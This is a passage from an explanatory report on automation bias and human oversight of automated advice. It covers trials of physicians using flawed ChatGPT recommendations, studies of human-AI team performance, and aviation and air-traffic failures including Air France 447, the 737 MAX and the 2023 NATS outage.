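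Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six *vignettes*, short written descriptions of invented patients. For every case, the physicians could use or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and they also had the usual reference sources. Twenty-two randomly chosen physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and the other 22 received unmodified recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

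Three doctors who did not know which group an answer came from marked the physicians' reasoning on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Physicians who received error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those who received flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

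The gap was wider for the physicians' first-choice diagnosis, at 90.5% against 76.1%, or 18.3 percentage points after adjustment. These scores are percentages of the available points, not of diagnoses that were correct. According to the trial's entry on MedPath, the best diagnosis earned 18 points and a clinically reasonable alternative earned nine.

Averaging over all six cases dilutes the effect of errors that appeared in only three. The unadjusted gap in reasoning scores was 11.6 points. If the planted errors did harm only in their own cases, scores in those cases fell by about 23 points. If the harm was also limited to the 70% of physicians who consulted ChatGPT, their scores in those cases fell by about 33 points. Both assumptions are rough. For example, a physician who catches one error may distrust the next recommendation, which would spread some of the loss to cases where the advice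 was good.

The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so, as in the mammography experiment, part of the gap may exist because sound advice helped rather than because flawed advice did harm.

Vignettes also leave out much of what might expose a wrong diagnosis in a hospital, such as a second examination of the patient, a laboratory result the next morning or a colleague who disagrees. Doctors may check more carefully when a real patient could come to harm, although many would have less time than the trial's 12.5 minutes per case. The error rate was also artificial. Users would soon stop trusting a program that was wrong in half its cases, but they might keep trusting one that was wrong once a month.

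An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues did include unaided work. McKnight's Senior Living reports that clinicians were right in 73.0% of cases on their own and gained 2.9 percentage points when they saw the predictions of a standard AI model. Predictions from a systematically biased model lowered their accuracy to 11.3 points below the unaided level. Because this loss was about four times the gain, clinicians would need the standard model in about four cases out of five to break even, if these rates held generally. That is close to the threshold in the cockpit experiment, but the two studies differ so much that this may be a coincidence.

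### Attempts to reduce the bias

Jabbour and colleagues also tried the most popular remedy, showing people the reasons behind a recommendation. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, explanations raised the accuracy of clinicians who used the biased model from 61.7% to 63.9%, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The researchers doubted that clinicians could serve as a safeguard against flawed AI.

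Skitka tested several simpler measures in a second cockpit experiment, with 144 students working alone or in pairs. She gave each student one of three kinds of training. She told one group that they could check the aid's recommendations against the instruments, and a second group that they had to. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half the students, the word "Verify" appeared with every recommendation.

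Only the lesson about errors made a measurable difference. Students who had it still followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong recommendations (43%), compared with 3.31 for students who were required to check the recommendations and 3.84 for students who were allowed to check them but not required to. Neither the word on the screen nor adding a second student reduced errors, although the second student also had a sheet of multiplication problems to do.

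None of these measures reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. A likely reason is that a wrong recommendation gives people something to check at a particular moment. When the aid gives no recommendation, a prompt that appears only with one is absent too, so people have to watch the instruments all the time, which is the work the aid was supposed to take off them.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried making airline pilots accountable for how they used the automation, but this had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more often and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

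Warning people about a program's error rate has had some success. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 175 students played doctors diagnosing an invented disease from images of tissue. The diagnosis depended on whether the tissue had more dark or light cells. The AI's suggestion was wrong for all ten of the 60 samples that had 40% dark cells. One group read at the start that 20% of the suggestions were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy.

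The uninformed group made more and more errors on the misleading samples. By the second half, students who had read the 20% warning made significantly fewer errors than the uninformed group. Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing errors works better than stressing accuracy. Their data do not establish this, because the two informed groups did not differ significantly from each other. Any figure may have been enough to make students more careful.

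Afterwards, the uninformed students also gave the closest estimate of the AI's error rate, 22.3% against a true rate of 16.7%. Like the students in the cockpit, they had a fair idea of how often the machine was wrong, which is not enough to know which suggestions to doubt, and they still followed it too often.

In a second experiment, a general warning about AI errors and biases also helped. In a third, students who worked without the AI made fewer errors than students who used it. People could do this task well by themselves, so the warning only recovered part of the loss the AI had caused.

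A more specific warning might help more. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. Unlike in the earlier trial, both groups received the errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic-light colour (red, amber or green). The rating averaged assessments by three language models from different families.

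Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be very small or almost twice the estimate. Because the two cues were shown together, their effects can't be separated. The case ratings are probably the more useful cue, because they direct attention to the recommendations most likely to be wrong. They may also have encouraged physicians to accept the correct ones.

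The result may not fully apply to errors that a chatbot makes by itself. Researchers planted the errors in this experiment, and three other models may find planted errors easy to recognise. A chatbot's own mistakes are more likely to occur in cases that other models also find difficult. If all four models are wrong for the same reason, which would be another common-cause failure, the traffic light will be green.

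### Refusing good advice

Another proposal is to make people decide before they see the advice, so that they have their own answer to compare with it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's military academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, who were also aged 25 or under and had attended university. Everyone decided before seeing the advice, so the experiment cannot show whether deciding first helps, but it does count both harmful responses to advice.

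Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right. When an AI contradicted a participant's first answer, the researchers classified the participant's response as follows.

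| | Participant switched to the AI's answer | Participant kept the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI was wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |
| AI was right | Correct use | *Algorithm aversion* |

There were only two possible answers, so participants who rejected wrong advice always ended up with the right one. In the formula for a human check, correct rejections raise *c* and algorithm aversion raises *o*. Someone who never changes an answer would show no automation bias but would also reject all the good advice.

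Cadets changed their answers little more than half as often as the public did. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while the description made little difference to the public. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person had no significant effect on either group. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets' trust is better calibrated, and suggest cautiously that military education and exposure to AI may be responsible.

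Skill could explain much of the difference. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public only 52%, barely better than chance. People who cannot do the task have good reason to accept advice from a system that is supposed to be well tested. If that advice is wrong, their choice appears in the table as automation bias, even though they gave the advice no more weight than the evidence warranted. The adviser's description was also unrelated to whether its advice was right, so the cadets' attention to testing could not raise their scores here, although it is sensible in an army. The public also took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time young people had become much more familiar with AI.

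On the easier aircraft, members of the public switched to the AI's wrong answer in 9% of trials. This figure is not comparable with the 65% in the cockpit experiment, because it leaves out people whose first answer already matched the wrong advice.

Routinely refusing a program's advice does the most harm when the program is very accurate, as in the lie-detection experiment. But Kahn and colleagues also quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. An accurate program's record therefore makes its users less likely to notice the few occasions when they should overrule it.

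### Pairs against the better partner

Most of these experiments measured errors that their designers had planted. To find out whether people and AI do better together when the AI makes its own mistakes, researchers have to measure the person alone, the AI alone, and the two combined. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected every study they could find that did this and appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. They found 106 experiments in 74 papers, with 370 comparisons.

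The experiments used different scales, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each difference into Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. Positive values below mean the combination did better.

| Combination compared with | Average *g* |
|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 |
| The better of person and AI | −0.23 |
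| The better of the two, where people were ahead | 0.46 |
| The better of the two, where AI was ahead | −0.54 |
| The better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, in creative tasks | 0.19 (not significant) |

The first two rows are compatible because one compares the combination of person and AI with the person alone, and the other compares it with the AI alone. A combination can do better than the person and still do worse than the AI, as the software and reviewer do in the worked example of a human check.

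The 95% confidence interval for the overall loss runs from −0.39 to −0.07, so the loss is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the better of two measured scores is a slightly harsh standard, because that score is often partly lucky, especially in a small experiment, and a company choosing in advance would not always pick the winner. Results varied greatly between experiments, so the average predicts little about any one workplace.

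The most important factor is whether the person or the AI performs better alone. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with earlier experiments in which an AI with the same accuracy helped people with different tasks.

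In one task, people had to recognise fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. Out of 1,000 reviews, the AI would get 270 wrong and the two together 310, so people must have spoiled 40 more of the AI's answers than they corrected. These totals aren't enough to calculate *c* and *o* separately, but people could, for example, have corrected 80 of the 270 wrong answers and spoiled 120 of the 730 right ones. Then *c* would be about 30% and *o* about 16%. With *a* at 27%, the check lowers errors only if *c* is more than 2.7 times *o*, and in this example it would be only 1.8 times.

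The other task was to classify pictures of birds. The AI was again right 73% of the time, so the threshold was still 2.7. People alone were right 81% of the time, and people and the AI together were right 90% of the time. The AI alone made 270 errors per 1,000 pictures and the combination made 100, so people corrected 170 more answers than they spoiled. They must have caught at least 63% of the AI's mistakes. If they spoiled 30 correct answers, they caught 74% of the mistakes, and *c* was about 18 times *o*.

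An identical accuracy rate is therefore weak evidence of whether a program needs a human check. The results are consistent with skilled people knowing when to trust the AI, but they do not prove it. People and the AI may also have struggled with different birds, which would make the AI's mistakes easy for people to see.

Much of the research had concentrated on explanations and confidence ratings, but neither made a significant difference to the combined performance. Vaccaro and colleagues think that dividing a task between the person and the machine in advance might work better than having both make the whole decision. Only three of the experiments had tried this, and their average result was positive (0.22) but too uncertain to count as evidence of a benefit.

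Stock orders and alarms involve decisions, so the losses in decision tasks are more relevant to them than the possible gain in creative work. MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* lists demand forecasting among the tasks in which AI alone beat both people alone and the two together. This agrees with the car-parts trial, where buyers' vetoes lowered profits overall. In the MIT Sloan article, Vaccaro also warns that organisations tend to overestimate their existing systems, and recommends randomised tests of all three arrangements.

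### Learning when to trust the machine

Participants in most of these experiments had little chance to find out when the AI was reliable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers and found that only ten included any condition in which people learned the correct answer after each case. A typical experiment was a single session with about 30 cases and no practice.

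Combinations did somewhat better when people had this feedback. The average *g* against the better partner was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, although neither was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its recommendations. With explanations but no feedback, combinations did clearly worse than the better partner (*g* = −0.31). With both, the average *g* was 0.30, but this estimate comes from only 24 comparisons and its interval is −0.18 to 0.48.

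This may be part of the reason explanations made no difference in the original analysis. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and people can learn which explanations to distrust only if they have seen how earlier cases turned out. But none of the studies randomly assigned who got feedback. The experiments with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways, and Berger and colleagues say only new experiments can establish the cause.

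In three studies with data on individual cases, participants gradually learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, but only when they had informative signals to learn from. At work, such signals may arrive late or be misleading. A radiologist may wait two years to learn of a missed cancer, and a supermarket's sales record leaves out the customers who found the shelf empty.

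## Ground warnings and autopilots in the airliner cockpit

Nobody decides when the machine will be wrong in a real cockpit, the way researchers did in the simulated one, but the aviation industry has records of jet accidents going back to the 1950s. These records show that automation has helped most clearly in preventing *controlled flight into terrain*, in which a crew flies a working aircraft into a hillside or the sea. These accidents tend to happen in cloud or darkness, when the pilots think they are higher than they are or in a different place.

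### A voice that says "pull up"

Airlines adopted the first ground-proximity warning systems in the 1970s. A radio altimeter measured the aircraft's height by timing the echo of radio waves from the ground directly below, and a computer compared that height with how fast it was shrinking. The lower the aircraft, the gentler the descent that set off the alarm. A descent of 3,000 feet a minute is unremarkable at 10,000 feet above the ground, but at 1,000 feet it leaves 20 seconds before impact.

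A radio altimeter cannot detect terrain ahead of the aircraft. Suppose an airliner flies level at 240 knots, or four nautical miles a minute, towards a ridge that rises above its altitude. The ground is flat until 1.6 nautical miles before the point of impact, then slopes upwards. The altimeter shows a constant height until the aircraft crosses the foot of the slope, 24 seconds before it would hit the ridge.

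Terrain awareness and warning systems, which followed in the 1990s, add a stored map of terrain heights. The computer takes the aircraft's position, usually from satellite navigation, projects its path from its speed, direction and rate of climb or descent, and compares that path with the terrain ahead. In the example, the system could alert the crew about a minute before impact, while the ground below is still flat. If they do not react, it gives a more urgent warning to pull up.

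Warning crews about the ground suits automated calculation unusually well because terrain is fixed, the computer needs only a few numbers, and the right response is nearly always to climb. Responding to a false alarm usually uses some extra fuel and requires a second approach, so designers can accept a few, but with too many, crews would learn to ignore the spoken warnings. The system can still fail to warn the crew if it has the wrong position or its map contains an error.

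Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) covers mostly Western-built commercial jets that carry more than 40 passengers. Over the past 20 years, the share of flights by aircraft with terrain warnings and a flight management system, a computer that handles navigation, rose from 68% to 99%. The ten-year average rate of fatal crashes into terrain fell by 94%.

The two changes match closely. The share of flights without the equipment fell 97%, from 32% to 1%. If only those flights had crashed into terrain, and at a constant rate, crashes would have fallen by about as much. But aircraft without the equipment were also older, and may have flown more often for airlines with weaker training or to airports with poorer navigation aids. The navigation computers probably also account for part of the decline in crashes, because a crew that knows where it is seldom needs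 a terrain warning.

The most modern jets have had no fatal crash of this kind in the past decade. However, IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, also counts propeller aircraft, and lists a turboprop that flew into terrain in the Commonwealth of Independent States in 2025, killing 48 people.

### Four generations of jets

Airbus divides jets into four generations by their cockpit technology. The rates below are ten-year averages per million flights. The averages for the third and fourth generations run to 2025. The first generation's ends in the early 1980s and the second's in the late 2000s, when each was down to little more than a million flights a year.

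| Generation | In service from | New technology | Fatal accidents | Aircraft destroyed or beyond economic repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Dials and early autopilots | 2.45 | 4.48 |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic thrust | 1.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 1988 | Computers that limit what the pilot's controls can do | 0.04 | 0.10 |

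The fatal accident rate of first-generation airliners was about 60 times that of the fourth generation, but the difference partly reflects other changes in aviation over those decades. Crew resource management, which trains pilots to share work and speak up when something looks wrong, became standard in the 1980s. From the 1990s, the industry paid more attention to how airlines as organisations find and manage hazards. Airbus credits regulation, training and safety culture as well as technology, but its figures don't show how much each contributed.

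The third and fourth generations offer a fairer comparison because both flew throughout the past ten years. Their fatal accidents differ by a factor of about three and a half. Differences between airlines and routes may still account for some of this gap. The last column exaggerates the gap because owners will write off an old aircraft after damage that would be worth repairing on a new one.

Airbus also has a commercial interest in the comparison, because its aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025. Its count for that year leaves out the June crash of a Boeing 787, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet established the cause. The three fatal accidents it includes killed 83. Including the 787 crash would raise the year's fatal accident rate from 0.09 to 0.11 per million flights, which is still very low.

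As crashes into terrain became rarer, loss of control in flight became the leading cause of fatal accidents, accounting for 32% of them since 2005. Fourth-generation jets address it with *fly-by-wire*, in which the pilot's stick sends commands to computers that move the control surfaces. The computers block commands that would take the aircraft outside safe limits, so this safeguard constrains the pilot rather than the software. Over the whole record, the fourth generation's rate of fatal accidents from loss of control is 91% lower than the third's.

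These aircraft had no fatal accident of that type in the ten years to 2025. Air France 447, an Airbus A330 of this generation, crashed in 2009, before that period began.

### Air France 447

The flight left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. About three and a half hours later, the captain went to rest and left two copilots in charge. The copilot who was flying, in the right-hand seat, had 2,936 hours of experience, 807 of them on this type of aircraft. The other had 6,547 hours, 4,479 of them on the type.

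The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigators, BEA, reconstructs what followed. Ice crystals probably blocked the *Pitot probes* at 35,000 feet, at night, on the edge of a bank of storm clouds. These forward-facing tubes measure the pressure of the oncoming air, from which the computers calculate airspeed. The probes are heated, but crystals can build up faster than the heaters can melt them. Such blockages usually clear within a minute or two.

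The A330 has three airspeed probes, and its flight control computers normally use the middle of the three speeds. If one speed differs too much from the others, the computers discard it and average the remaining two. If those two also disagree, the computers reject all three. A separate check looks for a sudden fall in the chosen speed. Comparing the speeds protects against one bad probe, but ice that affects all three at once is a common-cause failure, and it left the computers with no reliable speed. The autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05 UTC.

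A wing *stalls* when its *angle of attack*, the angle at which it meets the air, becomes too steep. The smooth flow over the wing breaks down and lift falls. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover, even though the aircraft is already losing height.

| Minutes and seconds after disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The right-seat copilot takes control and soon pulls the nose up |
| 0:05 | The stall warning sounds briefly, then again three seconds later |
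| 0:11 | The other copilot calls out that they have lost the speeds |
| 0:31 | The left-hand speed display is correct again, about 50 knots lower than before |
| 0:46 | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds; the pilot applies full thrust and keeps raising the nose |
| About 1:00 | All three speed displays agree; the aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet |
| About 1:37 | The captain returns; seconds later the stall warning stops, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
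| About 2:10 | The pilot lowers the nose and the stall warning returns |
| 4:12 | The ground-proximity system warns of the descent |
| 4:23 | The aircraft hits the Atlantic |

Everyone on board died. The fault that started the sequence had lasted about a minute, and the probes had been free of ice for at least the last three minutes. The ground-proximity warning came 11 seconds before impact, roughly 2,000 feet above the water, and could not help because the crew had already lost control.

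### The computers' part

Disconnecting the autopilot did not in itself put the aircraft in danger. In a simulation commissioned by BEA, with no pilot input, the aircraft gradually rolled to the left, but its pitch and altitude changed little. The disconnection also prevented the autopilot from steering by a false speed.

The computers had detected the conflict between the speeds, but the central warning display listed only its consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the automatic thrust. It showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have suggested to the crew that the danger was flying too fast.

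The speed error also made the displayed altitude wrong, because the computers use speed to correct the pressure reading from which they calculate altitude. The altitude shown to the pilot flying dropped by about 330 feet. He may first have pulled the nose up to regain height he had not lost.

He may have continued partly because of another display, the *flight director*, whose green bars show the pilot how to steer. During the emergency the bars disappeared and came back several times. When the long stall warning began, they indicated a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. BEA thinks the pilot probably tried to follow them, but it cannot be certain. If he did, he made the kind of commission error that researchers had deliberately produced in the simulated-flight experiments.

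The stall warning on Air France 447 had a flaw that appeared only in an extreme stall. Its sensors were small vanes that need airflow to work, so designers programmed the computers to reject their readings when all measured speeds fell below 60 knots, to prevent false alarms. The aircraft's nose was so high and its fall so steep that the measured speeds dropped below this limit, and the warning stopped while the aircraft was still deeply stalled.

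When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings recovered and the warning came back. At least twice he responded by raising the nose, which was the wrong action, and the warning stopped again. This pattern made the captain's task much harder, but it cannot explain the loss of control, because the warning had already sounded continuously for 54 seconds before it first stopped. By then, only an exceptionally clear-headed crew might have regained control.

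### The crew's part

The pilot flying raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft was soon climbing at up to 7,000 feet a minute. An airliner at that height does not have the engine power for such a climb, so the aircraft lost speed as it rose, until it was flying too slowly.

His colleague read out some of the warning messages, then noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. The pilot agreed and lowered the nose somewhat, but not enough to stop climbing. The two sidesticks on an A330 do not move together, so one pilot cannot easily see what the other is doing. His colleague then went back to reading out the warning messages and called the captain. Neither copilot started the procedure for unreliable airspeed, in which the crew sets a fixed pitch and thrust from memory, and nobody in the cockpit ever mentioned a stall.

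BEA could not establish why the pilot kept pulling. Surprise may explain why he first pulled back, but not why he continued for most of a minute. He may have feared overspeed, since he later said he had the impression of going fast and tried to extend the speedbrakes. Noise was also a problem, because a different alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning. Research on pilots has found that people under a heavy workload tend to rely more on what they see than on what they hear, and the stall warning had no display of its own to confirm it.

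### What the training had left out

Both copilots had practised approaches to a stall in a simulator, but only at about 10,000 feet and in sessions where they knew the warning was coming. Neither had trained in flying by hand at high altitude, where there is much less room for error. In cruise, only about 1.5 degrees of angle of attack separate an A330's normal flight from a stall warning, and turbulence alone can trigger the warning.

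The pilots had practised losing their airspeed readings within the previous six months. In that exercise the speeds disagreed but the warning display stayed empty, whereas over the Atlantic it filled with messages, so the failure looked different and more complicated. They had also been taught that the shaking that precedes a stall could come from flying too fast as well as too slowly, but on the A330 it occurs only near a stall.

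The captain's record did include simulator sessions at 33,000 and 35,000 feet, most recently in 1997, and one of them covered stalls. But he was out of the cockpit for the minute and a half when that experience would have been most useful.

### Handing over at the worst moment

In the *handover problem*, an automated system returns control to people when the task is hardest. An autopilot disconnects when its data become unreliable, and the storm that corrupts the data also makes the aircraft harder to fly. Within about five seconds, the copilots lost the autopilot, the automatic thrust, reliable speeds and the protection against stalling. Until then they had been monitoring, and Bainbridge had warned that operators in that role would lose practice and their feel for the process.

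A pilot's flying hours are a poor measure of readiness for such a moment. In the six months before the accident, the copilot who was flying logged 368 hours, 18 take-offs and 16 landings. If he steered by hand for ten minutes during each take-off and landing, he had less than six hours of manual practice, under 2% of his flying time, and none of it at cruising altitude.

Even so, the same handover usually ended well. BEA examined 13 earlier cases in which A330s or the closely related A340s lost reliable airspeed in cruise. The autopilot disconnected every time. Apart from five deliberate descents, the crews kept within about 1,000 feet of their altitude, and all of them regained the autopilot. The stall warning sounded in nine cases. In a separate 2003 incident, both pilots of a Brazilian A330 pulled the nose up when the autopilot disconnected. They pushed it down sharply when the stall warning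 sounded and stayed within 600 feet of their altitude.

Counting Air France 447, one in 15 known handovers ended in a crash. The true proportion was probably lower because crews did not report every incident fully. But a fallback that fails anywhere near that often is far less reliable than the rest of airline flying, and was acceptable only because it was so rarely needed.

In the 13 cases, the fallback also did not work as its designers had expected. No crew carried out the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and four did not identify the problem. Many crews who heard a stall warning in such conditions considered it inconsistent with the situation. The authorities had considered the risk under control partly because a procedure existed and no known incident had led to a large deviation, but those good outcomes hid that nobody was using the procedure.

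The safety plan assumed that a crew would first steady the aircraft and then diagnose the fault. BEA points out that a profound surprise can leave the crew unable to do either, and says the plan is then in "common failure mode". A second pilot gives limited protection against this, because both pilots have had the same training and see much the same displays.

A better handover would give the crew less to do in the first seconds. The procedure uses a fixed pitch and thrust that do not depend on airspeed, so a computer could in principle hold them while the pilots work out what has failed. Even a message saying that the airspeed readings were faulty would have pointed the pilots to the right procedure.

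### Lost skills or missing ones

Judging by the training records, a lack of training explains the accident at least as well as skill loss does. Nobody had taught the copilots high-altitude handling, so they could not have lost that skill. The study of Polish colonoscopies measured the same doctors' unaided work before and after the software arrived, but BEA had no comparable measurements for pilots.

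An internal Air France safety review found that long-haul pilots, and pilots the airline had trained from scratch, sometimes had poor flying skills. It also noted a loss of general aeronautical knowledge. These findings give some support to the broader concern that automation weakens pilots' skills, but the review does not show whether automation was responsible. Long-haul pilots also make few take-offs and landings because their flights are long. The review identified situational awareness, decision-making and teamwork as the most important factors in many incidents.

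The crew's careers show how the route into the job had changed. The captain had qualified on more than a dozen types of light aircraft and flown the Caravelle, a first-generation jet, before he moved to fly-by-wire Airbuses, in which computers process the pilot's control inputs. The younger copilot entered the airline's chosen flying school in late 2003 and was qualified on the A320 a year later. He had flown gliders, but the only airliners he had flown were fly-by-wire.

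From the summer of 2009, Air France had its Airbus pilots practise in the simulator for loss of airspeed readings in cruise, high-altitude flight without the normal protections, and stall warnings. BEA recommended that European regulators require regular practice of high-altitude stalls and add surprise to training, since a crew that knows the scenario in advance cannot practise being startled. It also asked them to review the 60-knot limit on the stall warning and the behaviour of the flight director. American and European regulators have since required airline pilots to train in recovering from stalls and other upsets.

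The airline also dealt with the cause by replacing this model of probe. It had already decided to do so after earlier icing incidents, and the first aircraft received the new probes on 30 May 2009, the day before Air France 447 took off. By 11 June the whole A330 and A340 fleet had them. Better probes make the handover rarer, but pilots still need training for the failures that remain and for those no one has thought of.

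The accident figures are consistent with an effect of the new training, but they cannot separate it from the effect of the spread of fourth-generation jets. According to Airbus, the rate of fatal accidents from loss of control fell by 72% in 20 years. Over the same period, fourth-generation jets made a growing share of flights, reaching 59% in 2025, and they had fewer such accidents even before the training changed.

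### The Boeing 737 MAX

The software on Air France 447 stopped acting when its sensors disagreed, whereas the software on the Boeing 737 MAX kept acting on wrong readings from a sensor. One MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all.

Boeing had added software called MCAS to push the nose down when the angle of attack became too high. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. When that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS lowered the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally. The pilots could counter it with a switch on the control column, but about five seconds after they released the switch, the software pushed the nose down again. The Indonesian captain brought the nose back up more than 20 times before handing the controls to his copilot, and the aircraft dived soon afterwards.

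Pilots could stop MCAS by cutting the electric power to the part of the tail it moved. Boeing had assumed that crews would recognise the fault within seconds from its effects. But the same bad sensor also set off a false stall warning and made the speed and altitude displays disagree, and Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual before the first crash. The day before that crash, a different crew had faced the same fault on the same Indonesian aircraft. With help from a third pilot travelling in the cockpit, they cut the power and landed safely.

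The Ethiopian pilots knew about MCAS, and they too cut the power to the motor that moves the tail. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail back by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

More practice in hand flying would not have removed either fault. Comparing the two sensors would have exposed the false reading, because only one was wrong. On the A330, comparing the three probes could show that something was wrong, but it could not give the true speed because all three were iced.

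Airbus counts the MAX as a third-generation aircraft although it is recent, so both crashes raise that generation's accident rate. When the MAX returned to service in late 2020, MCAS compared both sensors and switched itself off if they disagreed. It could also act only once each time the angle of attack became too high. Like the A330's autopilot, the new version therefore leaves the crew to fly the aircraft with a faulty sensor.

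## The failure of the UK flight-plan system in August 2023

On 28 August 2023, a bank holiday Monday and one of the busiest travel days of the year, a program that prepares flight plans for UK air traffic controllers shut down. Staff at seven terminals had to take over its work for the whole country, whereas a crew whose autopilot disconnects has to fly only one aircraft.

The program belongs to NATS, whose subsidiary NATS (En Route) Plc, or NERL, controls aircraft over the UK between airports. NERL's regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), appointed an independent panel to investigate. Most of this account comes from the panel's report, the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), and from an internal investigation by NATS.

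### From the airline to the controller

Before a flight enters controlled airspace, the airline files a plan giving the aircraft's type, speed and route. The route is largely a list of *waypoints*, named positions on the map. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, adds more waypoints and sends the plan to each country on the route that needs it. In the UK, a message switch passes it to the program at NATS's control centre in Swanwick, Hampshire. The program finds the part of the route in UK airspace and sends it to the system that supplies the controllers' workstations. Controllers use this information to identify each aircraft and see where it is going.

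People used to do most of this work by hand. By 2023 the program was processing 700 to 800 plans in a typical busy hour, and staff corrected the few it rejected. NATS had introduced the system in September 2018, and it had since handled more than 15 million plans without causing any delays.

Almost five years without a failure was limited evidence of reliability, because it was still compatible with an average of one failure every 20 months. By a standard rule of thumb, a period without failures only rules out, with 95% confidence, rates above three failures in a period of that length.

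### Two places called DVL

At 08:32 the program received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly. It correctly identified the waypoint APSOV as the entry point to UK airspace, then searched for the exit point. The first candidate, SITET, was one of the waypoints that Eurocontrol had added. The program accepted only points that were also in the airline's original plan, so it rejected SITET, and then ETRAT for the same reason.

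The third candidate was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. Deauville was not in the original plan either, but the route passed Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which has the same code. The program treated the two as the same place and accepted DVL as the exit. In the original plan, this exit point came long before the aircraft entered UK airspace.

The program detected that this was impossible, raised a critical error and disconnected itself from the controllers' system. The backup took over, received the same plan and did the same. Both had shut down within about 20 seconds.

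More than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with another, a problem the industry knows about. This failure also required one of the duplicates to come before UK airspace and the other after it, close to the exit. The airline's plan had to include the first duplicate but omit both the second and the true exit point. The same flight had operated on other days without trouble because its exact track varied.

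NATS had foreseen the general problem and specified in its design document how the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, should handle duplicate waypoints, but the manufacturer accidentally left that step out of the code. The tests used large numbers of past and simulated plans, but none contained this combination. The failure therefore came from a human error that the system's builders had made years earlier, a source of trouble that Bainbridge said designers tend to overlook.

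In June 2024, NATS discovered that the original 2018 software would not have failed. It had the same gap in its code, but a separate check would have detected the invalid result, and the software would have sent the plan to staff and continued processing the others. NATS had not known that this check existed. Frequentis Comsoft rewrote much of the program in 2021 for a change to Scottish airspace, and the new version did not include the check. The CAA did not audit the rewrite because it seemed unlikely to create significant safety risks. The version that failed had therefore been in use for less than three years, and the earlier, safer version had processed some of the 15 million plans in the system's record.

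### A safe stop with an identical backup

The shutdown kept a false route from reaching controllers, which was the safety concern that mattered most to NATS. Controllers keep aircraft apart partly by relying on the routes they are shown, so a wrong route can be more dangerous than a missing one. The shutdown also set off an alarm at once, as Bainbridge thought automatic systems should. The software on the Boeing 737 MAX, by contrast, had kept acting on a false reading. NATS later checked radar data and safety reports from that day and found no flight safety event caused by the failure.

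The backup, however, could not protect against this fault. It had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, so it could have taken over after a hardware failure. But it ran the same software on the same type of hardware, so the error was a common-cause failure. Calculation has an advantage over clerks because it is consistent, but here that consistency guaranteed that the backup would fail too.

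A backup with independently written software might have read the plan correctly. NATS uses different software in the main and backup systems for its most safety-critical functions, such as radar and radio communication with aircraft. It judged that developing and approving a second flight-plan program would cost too much, and neither NATS nor Frequentis Comsoft knew of any air traffic service that had one.

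It would have been easier to stop the backup from receiving a message that had just shut down the primary system. Frequentis Comsoft told the panel that, with hindsight, the designers should have done this. The backup could then have moved on to the next flight plan in the queue, provided that somebody dealt with the skipped one.

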